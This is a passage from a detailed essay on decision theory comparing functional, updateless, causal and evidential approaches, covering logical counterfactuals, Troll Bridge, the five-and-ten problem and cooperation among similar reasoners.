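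The size of the numbers may also distort people's reactions. Another commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but carries the same tiny risk of burning to death, and expects that most people would not touch it. That reluctance has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, being willing to take Left costs $10 on average, while being willing to take Right costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine in the left box still takes it. This seems less horrifying than taking the bomb, but she still knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

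The most direct reply to Guaranteed Payoffs, made by Stuart Armstrong, is that it also rules out paying Parfit's driver. Vaniver gives another example, in which a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor pays out only if it expects that she would pay after losing. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after a loss, so she never collects when she wins, while an agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. People who already think it rational to pay in these cases have a reason to reject the principle. Vaniver concedes that the step from considering only what one's act causes to considering everything connected with it needs a better justification than its supporters have given.

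One of MacAskill's objections rests on a misunderstanding. He imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks FDT, as the paper presents it, recommends avocado because that was best according to her prior. Demski replies that the best policy by that prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. FDT-action also recommends hummus, for the same reason that Dai's AI learns from the urn without updating. The objection applies only to an agent that ignores its input altogether, which no version of UDT or FDT does.

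### Commitment and resolute choice

MacAskill thinks a causal theorist can keep much of what makes FDT attractive by evaluating acts and dispositions separately. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. He treats blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker the same way. Becoming someone who pays the driver causes the driver to stop, so a causal theorist can recommend becoming that person and still call the payment irrational.

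Some recent defenders of updateless advice similarly describe it as a theory of commitment, not of rational choice at the moment of action. Even causal theorists agree that an agent who expects blackmail should commit to refusing if she can do so before the blackmailer decides. She could go further and resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. If she later faces Bomb and takes Left, she is keeping that resolution and need not claim that burning to death is the best choice available to her. This makes the advice easier to accept while leaving it almost unchanged.

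However, it is unclear whether such a resolution is still a choice when the time comes. Schwarz uses "committing" to mean what other philosophers call binding, which turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything based on its own information and goals. Binding could explain how someone comes to take Left, but it gives no reason to take Left to someone still free to choose. In the discussion of Bomb, one commenter observed that a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Someone sympathetic to UDT replied that she had not in fact done so, and that taking Right was therefore rational given her values. Despite that sympathy, this person did not know how to answer the argument without showing that such selfishness is a mistake.

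The philosopher Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choice" for carrying out an earlier plan even when one would now prefer something else. A resolute agent and an updateless agent can act the same way for different reasons. Suppose both have planned to pay in counterfactual mugging, and the coin lands tails. The resolute agent updates on tails, sees that paying will now lose her $100 and gain her nothing, and pays because that was the plan. The updateless agent still gives heads and tails equal weight, so paying has a higher expected value than refusing, and she prefers to pay.

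Resolute and updateless agents behave differently when they never made a plan. Suppose an agent first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails. A resolute agent has no earlier decision to honour, so she refuses. An updateless agent works out which response would have been best before the toss, and pays. They also differ when the plan was bad. If both had foolishly resolved to refuse, the resolute agent would still refuse, but the updateless agent would pay.

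FDT is closer to updateless choice in this respect. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agents act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act, whether or not they ever did. But the agent has to judge what would have been ideal from some earlier point of view, and P determines how much earlier. Under UDT, that point of view comes before everything the agent remembers. An FDT agent who updates P every night goes back only to the morning of the current day, so she would pay Omega if the coin landed today and refuse if it landed yesterday.

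## Conditioning on an output or intervening on it

Soares and Fallenstein named policy selection and *logical counterfactuals* as two ideas that pointed beyond the standard decision theories. Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would follow if a program returned something it does not return. The policy versions of UDT and FDT agree about policy selection and can agree about observations, but Dai and MIRI's researchers disagree about logical counterfactuals.

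In an e-mail that Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong, Soares gave Dai's reluctance to endorse causal-style graphs as one reason MIRI did not call its theory "UDT". As far as Soares could recall, this was also one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Soares had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to allow for Dai's approach, although he disagreed with Dai and the paper did not emphasize that approach.

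A reader then asked Dai why he preferred to condition on a logically uncertain distribution, and he gave three reasons. Conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant to him, and he knew of no compelling argument for the graph-based approach. He accepted that evidential-style UDT had unresolved problems and was happy for people to explore the causal style, but he was not convinced that it would solve them. Finally, he had originally specified UDT in the evidential way, so readers who saw his name on a paper about a causal-style theory would wonder what had changed his mind.

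The historical reason explains the author list but has no bearing on who is right, and elegance matters little if conditioning cannot be made to work. Most of the dispute is therefore about the problems each method runs into.

### Two operations on one statement

Both methods can start from the same statement, "S outputs a on x", where S is the agent's program, x is its observation and a is a possible output. Dai chose this form because an agent that conditions on "I do a" needs to specify what "I" refers to. He thinks that treating "I" as a basic element of the agent's world-model causes all kinds of problems, whereas a claim about source code is mathematical. The drawback is that the agent must assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

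Call the statement A. An agent that conditions on it scores the output a by

E(V | A) = Σ U(o) × P(o and A) / P(A)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. Any fact correlated with A can become more or less likely, whatever the reason for the correlation.

An agent that intervenes uses E(V | do(A)) instead. It cuts the node for S's output on x off from whatever influences it and sets it to a, so only what lies downstream can change. (To compare policies, replace A with "S follows policy π".)

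If no arrows lead into the node, intervening cuts nothing, so it gives the same result as conditioning as long as A has a positive probability. This is the case in the FDT graph for Newcomb's problem, where both methods recommend taking one box.

Conditioning and intervening give different results when something is correlated with the output but does not depend on it. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to T, a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted. If T is true, a cipher the agent already relies on is insecure, which will cost it $1,000. Outputting "left" earns $100 and outputting "right" earns nothing. The agent suspects that its heuristics draw on the same mathematics as T, so it gives S a 90% chance of outputting "left" if T is true and a 10% chance if T is false.

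- Conditioning on "left" raises the probability of T to 90%, so "left" is worth $100 − $900 = −$800. Conditioning on "right" lowers it to 10%, so "right" is worth −$100.
- Intervening leaves T at 50%, so "left" is worth −$400 and "right" is worth −$500.

The conditioning agent gives up $100 to avoid bad news about a cipher that its choice cannot affect. A defender of Dai can answer that S chooses by comparing these scores, and that an agent that understands this will see that T has no influence on the output, so the correlation will disappear. Evidential theorists give a similar answer, known as the tickle defence, to the smoking lesion. Self-knowledge does not always remove the correlation, as Troll Bridge will show.

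In the discussion of riceissa's post, Demski suggested sorting decision theories by whether they are evidential or causal and by whether they are logical. Under this scheme, FDT and Dai's version of UDT are both logical, but FDT is causal and Dai's version of UDT is evidential. riceissa's table lists both as "logical", so it doesn't show this difference.

| | Supposes a physical act | Supposes the output of a procedure |
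|---|---|---|
| By conditioning | EDT | UDT, as Dai describes it |
| By intervening | CDT | FDT, as in equation (4) |

### The "true" operator

Yudkowsky and Soares first write their rule without a graph:

FDT*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The operator "true" takes a logical sentence and changes P to represent a scenario in which that sentence holds. In their example, an agent supposes that the twin prime conjecture is false and asks how likely the Riemann hypothesis would then be. (Nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis when they wrote this in 2017.)

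The paper then says it is unclear how to define such an operator. To get around this, it gives the agent a graph G that shows how changing a logical variable would affect every other variable. Pearl's do( ) can then replace "true", which produces equation (4).

Their ninth footnote mentions another way to fill the gap. Some functional decision theorists hope that research on counterpossibles will produce a method for conditioning on logical facts. In slightly tidied notation, the rule would then be

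FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

The footnote calls this "an evidential version of FDT". It has the form that Dai wants and is presumably the possibility that Soares had tried to leave open. Yudkowsky and Soares do not adopt it because they know of no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, such as "FDT outputs a₂" when it actually outputs a₁. Dai's approach is to condition while the agent is still uncertain which sentence is false, which helps only while that uncertainty lasts.

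Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant meant to avoid impossible suppositions, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, f, in place of its actual function, d. An agent could run f without contradiction. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of d. For the prediction to change with the choice, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which reintroduces a counterpossible.

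Chris Leong, who had asked Dai for his reasons, also wondered whether UDT needs logical uncertainty for ordinary cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Demski replied that a standard game-theoretic version of UDT can handle many such problems. That version takes for granted which part of the world is the agent, which is one of the things Dai wanted to explain.

### Blackmail and cosmic rays

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT agents go wrong because they cannot imagine breaking any correlation between their actions and the world. Since Dai's UDT also uses conditioning, the same complaint might apply to it.

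One of their examples is XOR blackmail, in which a letter demanding money arrives only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence does not help her. An updateless agent that conditions on its policy refuses. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

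| Policy for a letter | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $1,000,000p |

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − p). If p is 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990. The agent refuses, as an FDT agent does.

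Conditioning on the policy leaves p unchanged, because people who would pay are as likely to have termites as people who would refuse. Paying and having termites are correlated only among people who have received a letter, and an agent that never updates on the letter does not consider only those people. EDT goes wrong here because it combines conditioning with updating.

The *cosmic ray problem* adds dollar amounts to the earlier case of an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. The agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If an EDT agent expects to take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck her. She expects a net loss of $900 from taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

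Dai's agent conditions on what its program outputs, and the ray interferes between the output and the act. Let e be the chance of a ray, whatever the program outputs. Then

- outputting "$100" is worth (1 − e) × $100 + e × ($1 − $1,000) = $100 − $1,099e;
- outputting "$1" is worth (1 − e) × $1 + e × ($100 − $1,000) = $1 − $901e.

The agent outputs "$100" whenever e is below one half. The correlation that caused problems for EDT was between the ray and the physical action, and it disappears when the agent conditions on the output instead.

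However, the ray also helped EDT by giving a small positive probability to acts the agent would otherwise never perform, which made it possible to condition on them. It can't do the same for a program's output, because a ray can change what a computer does but not what the program mathematically returns. If Dai's agent becomes certain that S outputs "$1", then "S outputs $100" has probability zero, and the agent can't condition on it.

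### Five and ten

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) describes the simplest case of this kind. An agent in a deterministic world knows its own source code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its world-model assigns probability 1 to taking the $5. The expected value of taking the $10 is therefore undefined, and depending on how the program handles undefined values, the agent may always take the $5, which makes its world-model accurate.

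The same thing can happen to an agent that relies on proofs. Suppose it looks for a proof of what taking each bill would yield and acts on the first complete comparison it finds. Let C be the claim "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If C has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the $5. The first half of C is then true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. The system can prove that statement by the reasoning above, so it can prove C, and an agent that finds this proof first takes the $5.

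An agent that intervenes on its output avoids this problem. It sets its output to "take the $10", finds that this brings $10, and takes it regardless of what it had expected itself to do. But Taylor points out that CDT has a different problem here. If the agent always takes the $10, the world it imagines for taking the $5 breaks a physical law, which could change more than which bill it takes. For FDT, the broken law is one of arithmetic, so the graph has to limit what else changes.

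In *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) continued a defence of EDT from an earlier post. He conceded that he had left out an important argument for CDT, which is that EDT can require an agent to condition on something impossible. Dai cited this post and the ones it links to when he explained why he was not convinced that graphs were the solution.

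Taylor had raised the objection in a comment on Christiano's earlier post, and also found a way for evidential theorists to meet it. The belief that leads the agent to take the $5 fails if the agent gives any positive probability to taking the $10, because conditioning on taking it then gives exactly $10. Taylor therefore uses limits to define probabilities conditional on actions that have probability zero. The agent considers beliefs that give every option positive probability, calculates the conditional probabilities under those beliefs, and takes their limit as the probability of the unlikely options shrinks towards zero.

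The formal version uses a *conditional oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including those involving programs that consult the oracle. Taylor proves that there is a probability distribution over such oracles whose answers about itself are correct in this limiting sense, and that an EDT agent using any such distribution always takes the $10. The idea resembles "trembling hand" equilibrium in game theory, which requires strategies to remain sensible when players occasionally make mistakes.

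This removes the simplest objection to conditioning, but Dai cannot adopt it as it stands. Taylor's theorems cover a finite set of programs with access to an oracle, and the post leaves open whether the method can be combined with logical uncertainty. With three or more bills, Taylor splits the agent into a chain of smaller agents, each of which either takes a bill or passes the choice on. According to a correction to the post, this sometimes fails because an early agent may expect a later one to choose badly.

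For a real agent, conditioning on an action can be unreliable even when the action has positive probability. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* compares two ways of estimating an action's value in a game of chicken, where each player can swerve or go straight. One inserts the action into a model of the game. The other inserts the whole agent and then conditions on its taking the action. The second method predicts the payoff more accurately, but its estimate can be nonsense for an action that the agent almost never takes.

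### Troll Bridge

The *chicken rule* is a common way to stop an agent from proving what it will do. An agent following this rule immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. If its logic is consistent, it can then never find such a proof, and the proof of C fails. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which this kind of protection backfires. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

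An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and not crossing is worth 0. In the first version, the agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge if those axioms are inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If B is the claim "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", the agent can reason as follows.

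1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. It crosses only if it has also proved that crossing brings 0 or 10, so arithmetic proves two different payoffs for crossing.
3. Arithmetic can also check that the agent's program does cross, so it proves a contradiction.
4. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable. The agent proves B and stays behind.

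In this version, the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded seems wrong, but Demski does not object to its decision. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

In the probabilistic version, the decision itself looks wrong. The agent assigns probabilities, giving probability 1 to whatever is provable. Under a form of the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose again that B is provable and the agent crosses. The agent was certain of getting −10, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule rather than expected value, and the bridge explodes. By Löb's theorem, B is again provable. The agent therefore stays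 behind, even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and still gain 10 from a safe crossing, because it never weighs the risk.

Demski has come to think of this problem as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, an agent avoids an act because it would be evidence of an internal fault, although avoiding the act does not affect the fault. The two features that protected UDT from the earlier objections don't help here, because there is no observation to leave out of the calculation and the harmful correlation is with the program's output itself.

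An agent that intervenes can cross if its graph does not place the consistency of arithmetic downstream of its output. The probability c that arithmetic is inconsistent then stays the same whatever the agent supposes about itself. Under the first version's terms, crossing is worth 10(1 − c) − 10c = 10 − 20c, so the agent crosses when c is below one half.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent would cross only after proving that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological, but compared it to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it. The player should first work out where the move leads. Otherwise the move may look insane only because the player avoids it. This comparison is strongest against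 the probabilistic agent, which had no independent reason to think crossing was foolish.

Experience does not necessarily help. If the agent crosses at random now and then to learn that the bridge is safe, a troll adapted to this agent blows up the bridge on exactly those occasions, because crossing at random is also a "dumb reason". Demski also considers an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that improve with more computation. This agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can do better, since it will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

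Demski's later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) discusses two easy ways to pass the test. An agent can follow logic more loosely, so that a proof does not force it to be certain, or it can use a theory with its own counterfactuals, based on physical or logical causation. FDT takes the second approach. Demski wanted a more demanding solution, in which the agent fully respects logic and still crosses, but had not yet built one.

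### Where the graph comes from

FDT passes Troll Bridge only if someone has drawn the right graph. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, an FDT agent might refuse to cross too. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They are not sure that this can be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework, and call it "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

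Pearl's method is hard to extend to mathematics partly because it relies on experiments, such as turning on a sprinkler to see whether the grass gets wet. These have no obvious counterpart in mathematics, since nobody can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 to see what calculators would show.

Logical implication also has no direction. Suppose an agent's program S and a predictor's program S′ always give the same answer. Each answer implies the other, so implication alone doesn't determine whether an arrow runs from S to S′, from S′ to S, or to both from a third node. If the arrow runs from S to S′, setting S to "one box" changes the prediction, and the agent takes one box. If it runs from S′ to S, the intervention cuts it, the prediction stays the same, and the agent takes both. A conditioning agent takes one box in either case, because conditioning ignores the direction of the arrows. This may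 be the best practical argument for Dai's side.

It is also unclear which other facts an imagined change should affect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT's suppositions to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem were false. Some facts about those curves would have to change and others should presumably stay the same, but there is no accepted rule for telling which.

They reply that an agent does not need a complete theory of counterpossibles, only answers to narrower questions, such as how a particular predictor's prediction would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output. People often notice when someone is predicting them and can think sensibly about it. Mathematicians also reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is some evidence that workable methods exist, but the mathematicians' example supports Dai at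 least as much, because they are reasoning under uncertainty about a claim that might be true, and they do not need a graph to do it.

Another approach is to look for the missing structure in the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of a false statement A if there is a short proof of B from A and any proof that A is false is much longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that has one action paying 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while anything else pays 5. Under the conjecture, one of the agent's possible choices has a genuine counterfactual consequence that, intuitively, is not a real consequence. Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to this kind of proposal.

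*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents EDT, CDT and FDT in a common framework, which makes their assumptions easier to compare. Its graphs add a second node for each ordinary variable, representing the mechanism that sets the variable's value. An agent's decision rule therefore has its own node, separate from the act, and a predictor's behaviour can depend on the rule without depending on the act. The framework does not by itself determine which arrows an agent should draw between the mechanisms.

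The same gap appears in a Python program that Alex Flint posted in 2026 in the discussion of riceissa's comparison. The program implements CDT, EDT and a form of FDT. Its decision rules take only about 45 lines, which shows how little is left to do once somebody has written down the possible worlds and chosen where to intervene. The program could not handle XOR blackmail because Flint had not yet included observations. He also asked readers how to add UDT.

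Demski (2018) argues in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that the choice between the two operations may matter less than it seems, because an agent's counterfactual predictions should match the results it experiences when it acts. If the agent predicts $10 by intervening on an action but gets $5 whenever it takes that action, the graph needs correcting. Conditional probabilities would then be used to check the graph, and the two methods would eventually agree.

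The argument depends on several assumptions. Demski found it hardest to accept that when an agent chooses at random, the randomization alone determines its action. The check also requires experience of each option, or at least a reliable way to estimate its outcome. An agent that never crosses the troll's bridge gets no such experience, and one that crosses only at random sees the bridge explode every time.

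## Which other agents' choices depend on one's own

The choice between conditioning and intervening matters in practice when an agent deals with others who think much as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the simplest such case, a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. The two cannot communicate, but they know that they reason alike. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

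In a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, a causal agent defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of one function, so she compares the $1,000,000 she gets if both cooperate with the $1,000 she gets if both defect, and she cooperates. Exact copies that follow UDT also cooperate.

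### Reasoners who are only similar

Exact twins are rare. Suppose the other player is merely similar. Let r be the probability that it cooperates if one's own output is "cooperate", and s the probability that it cooperates if one's own output is "defect". Then

- cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000;
- defecting is worth s × $1,001,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma an agent receives $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates, plus $1,000 if she herself defects. Let r be the probability that the other player would cooperate if she cooperated, and s the probability that the other player would cooperate if she defected. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when r − s is more than 0.001. If the other player is her exact twin, r = 1 and s = 0, so she should cooperate. A causal agent always sets r equal to s, so she defects. An agent with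 r = 0.02 and s = 0.01 should cooperate even though the other player will almost certainly defect, because her expected payoff is $20,000 if she cooperates and $11,000 if she defects.

The threshold is this low because defecting gains so little under the paper's payoffs. Suppose the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation. If the other player matches one's choice with probability q, whether one cooperates or defects, cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, compared with 50.05% under the paper's payoffs.

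UDT and FDT can disagree about r and s. Dai's agent conditions on its own output, so any correlation between the two programs in its logical uncertainty can make r and s differ, even if the other program is not equivalent to S.

An FDT agent gets different values for r and s only if her graph has a path from her function to the other player's act. A single node could stand for both players' outputs, if they compute the same function on the same inputs. Or an arrow could run from her function to the other player, if the other player's choice is worked out from hers, as a predictor's guess is. A common influence on both players is not enough, because intervening on her function cuts the arrow from that influence to her function.

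On a strict reading of equation (4), shared nodes are rare, because a node's name includes the agent's probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x. Two agents who follow FDT perfectly but hold slightly different beliefs therefore have different nodes. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for the smoking lesion likewise has separate nodes for agents with different preferences. Yet MIRI describes two agents who know they both follow FDT as cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because each runs the same procedure. The same procedure can give different outputs when its inputs differ.

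### Kollin's realistic twins

Sylvester Kollin develops this point in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. No real agent can run the ideal form of either theory, so it has to approximate, for instance by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb for planning. Two agents will almost certainly do this differently, which makes their programs different functions that need separate nodes. Kollin places both nodes downstream of a third, representing what the ideal theory recommends, and assumes that the two agents' errors are independent once that recommendation is fixed. When one agent intervenes on its own node, the other's is unaffected, so r equals s and both agents defect.

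As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each approximation follows the ideal 90% of the time.

- If the agent conditions on its own output being "cooperate", the ideal theory probably recommends cooperating, so r is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same reasoning, s is 0.18. Cooperating is worth $820,000 and defecting $181,000.
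- If the agent intervenes, the other player's chance of cooperating stays at 50%. Cooperating is worth $500,000 and defecting $501,000.

More generally, if each approximation is right with probability a, conditioning gives r − s = (2a − 1)². Even agents that follow the ideal only 52% of the time would cooperate.

Kollin also requires that there be no "screening off", meaning that nothing the agent knows makes the correlation disappear. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, r − s falls to about 0.066, and it still cooperates. At 99.99% the difference is about 0.0007, and it defects. By then the agent's own output gives it almost no evidence about the ideal theory, and the remaining variation in output comes from independent errors. So in Kollin's model, conditioning leads to cooperation only while the agent is still a little unsure of what it ought to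 do.

Kollin considers several ways of rescuing FDT, one of which is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. If the probability of that is m, then r − s equals m, and with the paper's payoffs a probability of one in a thousand is enough for FDT to recommend cooperating. Kollin thinks the probability is too small, because there are many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference breaks the link. In the game that pays 3, 1, 5 and 0, m would have to exceed one third even in the best case.

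Another suggestion is that the prisoner's dilemma is easy enough for both agents to do exactly what the ideal theory recommends, even if they only approximate it on other problems. Kollin replies that they would have to agree exactly on which problems are easy and which are hard. That assumes a node is a table of everything an algorithm would do. In equation (4) a node covers only the output for one observation, so a disagreement about an unrelated problem should not stop their choices in the prisoner's dilemma from depending on each other, though the agents would still need matching beliefs.

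An agent might also imagine that it is the ideal theory, upstream of both players. Kollin argues that this backfires. Each player then believes that it is the ideal agent and that its opponent only imagines being one. It expects the opponent to cooperate, because the opponent thinks that both players are ideal. An ideal agent does better by defecting against such an opponent, so both players defect.

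One reader replied that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously, since people add these nodes to a causal model as a practical way to work out what happens when they decide, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* supports this more relaxed reading. Soares and Levinstein describe the twin as running the agent's algorithm or "a close approximation" of it, and hold that the outputs of an agent and a decent but imperfect model of her "should still counterfactually covary". They also admit that nobody has a full theory of similarity between functions.

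The relaxed reading threatens the advantage FDT was supposed to have over EDT, which is that it ignores correlations that do not reflect real dependence. If an FDT agent may draw an arrow to anyone who reasons rather like her, she needs a reason not to draw one to the cancer in the smoking lesion problem. Correlation with her choice cannot distinguish the two cases, because the cancer correlates with it too. Kollin has not shown that every possible graph makes FDT defect, but defenders who want it to cooperate need to explain which similarities justify an arrow.

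This difficulty affects Newcomb's problem less. If the predictor works by approximating the agent's own approximation, the prediction depends on that approximation, so FDT still recommends taking one box. A predictor who is just a good psychologist may be more like the imperfect twin, and Kollin leaves that case open.

Kollin acknowledges that conditioning does not guarantee cooperation either. Agents with little computing power may misjudge how closely they are correlated, and agents that developed from different starting principles may not be closely correlated at all. Kollin does not think any neutral measure of performance favours one method, but takes it as basic that a reasonable theory should recommend cooperating with a similar opponent, and prefers conditioning for that reason.

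### Voters and future selves

Yudkowsky and Soares want dependence to extend beyond exact copies. In one of their closing examples, an agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They write that ten CDT agents who know one another's theory stay home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. An FDT agent votes, without any altruism, because she recognises that all ten will reason symmetrically.

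If one node determines all ten votes, voting is worth $999,000 and staying at home nothing. But logical dependence matters much less here than in the twin's dilemma. Let r now be the probability that all nine others vote if she does. Voting is worth r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should vote whenever r is above 0.1%. A causal agent makes the same calculation without having to believe that the others' votes depend on hers. She votes even if she thinks that each of the others will vote independently with a probability of 47%. Everyone voting is a Nash equilibrium, as is everyone staying at home, and FDT helps the group to reach the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so an agent who thinks her choice makes no difference to the other player's will defect however likely she thinks the other is to cooperate.

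Their other example concerns one person over time. Getting fit would take a few dozen visits to the gym and is worth $1,000,000 to her, while skipping a session is worth $1,000. A causal agent always skips, because she does not believe going today is either necessary or sufficient for going in future. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision resembles this week's. If the two do not differ in any relevant way, she should assume that going today means she will also go next week, so she goes.

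Some difference always exists, though. By next week she will remember this week's session, so her observation will have changed and equation (4) will assign her a new node. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently consider that difference irrelevant, and most people would agree. But the equation has no term for relevance, so the person who draws the graph has to judge which differences are relevant.

### Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a system runs

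MacAskill doubts that anyone could supply it in a principled way. His argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* runs as follows.

1. What FDT recommends depends on whether some other system, such as a predictor, runs the agent's algorithm or one suitably related to it.
2. Which algorithm a physical system runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing about the system itself makes one interpretation the correct one.
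4. So there is no fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore none about what FDT recommends.

MacAskill illustrates the second and third premises with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first would not. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about which description is right.

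Stuart Armstrong answered that the calculators are clearly *isomorphic*, meaning that the states and outputs of each can be translated into those of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. If an agent says "two boxes" in English and its simulation says "deux boîtes" in French, the agent should compare the pair "one box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". The agent and its simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but those differences don't affect the boxes.

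This resolves the calculator example. Whichever way one reads the minus sign, anybody who knows the first display can work out the second, and a predictor who wrote all her predictions in reverse would be just as good a predictor. It is a weaker reply to another part of MacAskill's argument, which is that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, a great many systems run a great many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent imagining a different output would then have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice. Excluding such cases requires restricting which mappings are allowed. Armstrong suggests that people use the interpretation relevant to the problem, but this assumes that they can already tell what is relevant.

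Demski accepted that a satisfactory account of computation should not have this consequence, and called the consequence one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. But he thinks people need one anyway. Anyone who believes that whether an organism suffers depends on the computations in its brain must also believe that there are facts about which computations its brain performs. Demski added that a Bayesian already treats the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective and could treat logical counterfactuals the same way, though he conceded that less indeterminacy is still better than more. The argument about suffering will not persuade someone who rejects computational theories of mind, but many other people cannot use premise 3 against FDT without giving up something else they believe.

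### Small differences and sudden switches

MacAskill has a related objection about borderline cases. In his example, a physical process gives people a tendency to take one box and also determines whether the opaque box contains money. The choice and the money are merely correlated, as in the smoking lesion problem, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor, FDT must at some point switch to recommending one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

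In another version, someone inspects the process and fills the box if the process will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box, merely because the influence passes through a person. Vaniver disputes this because the process is still upstream of the agent's decision, so the money does not depend on her decision function and she should still take both boxes.

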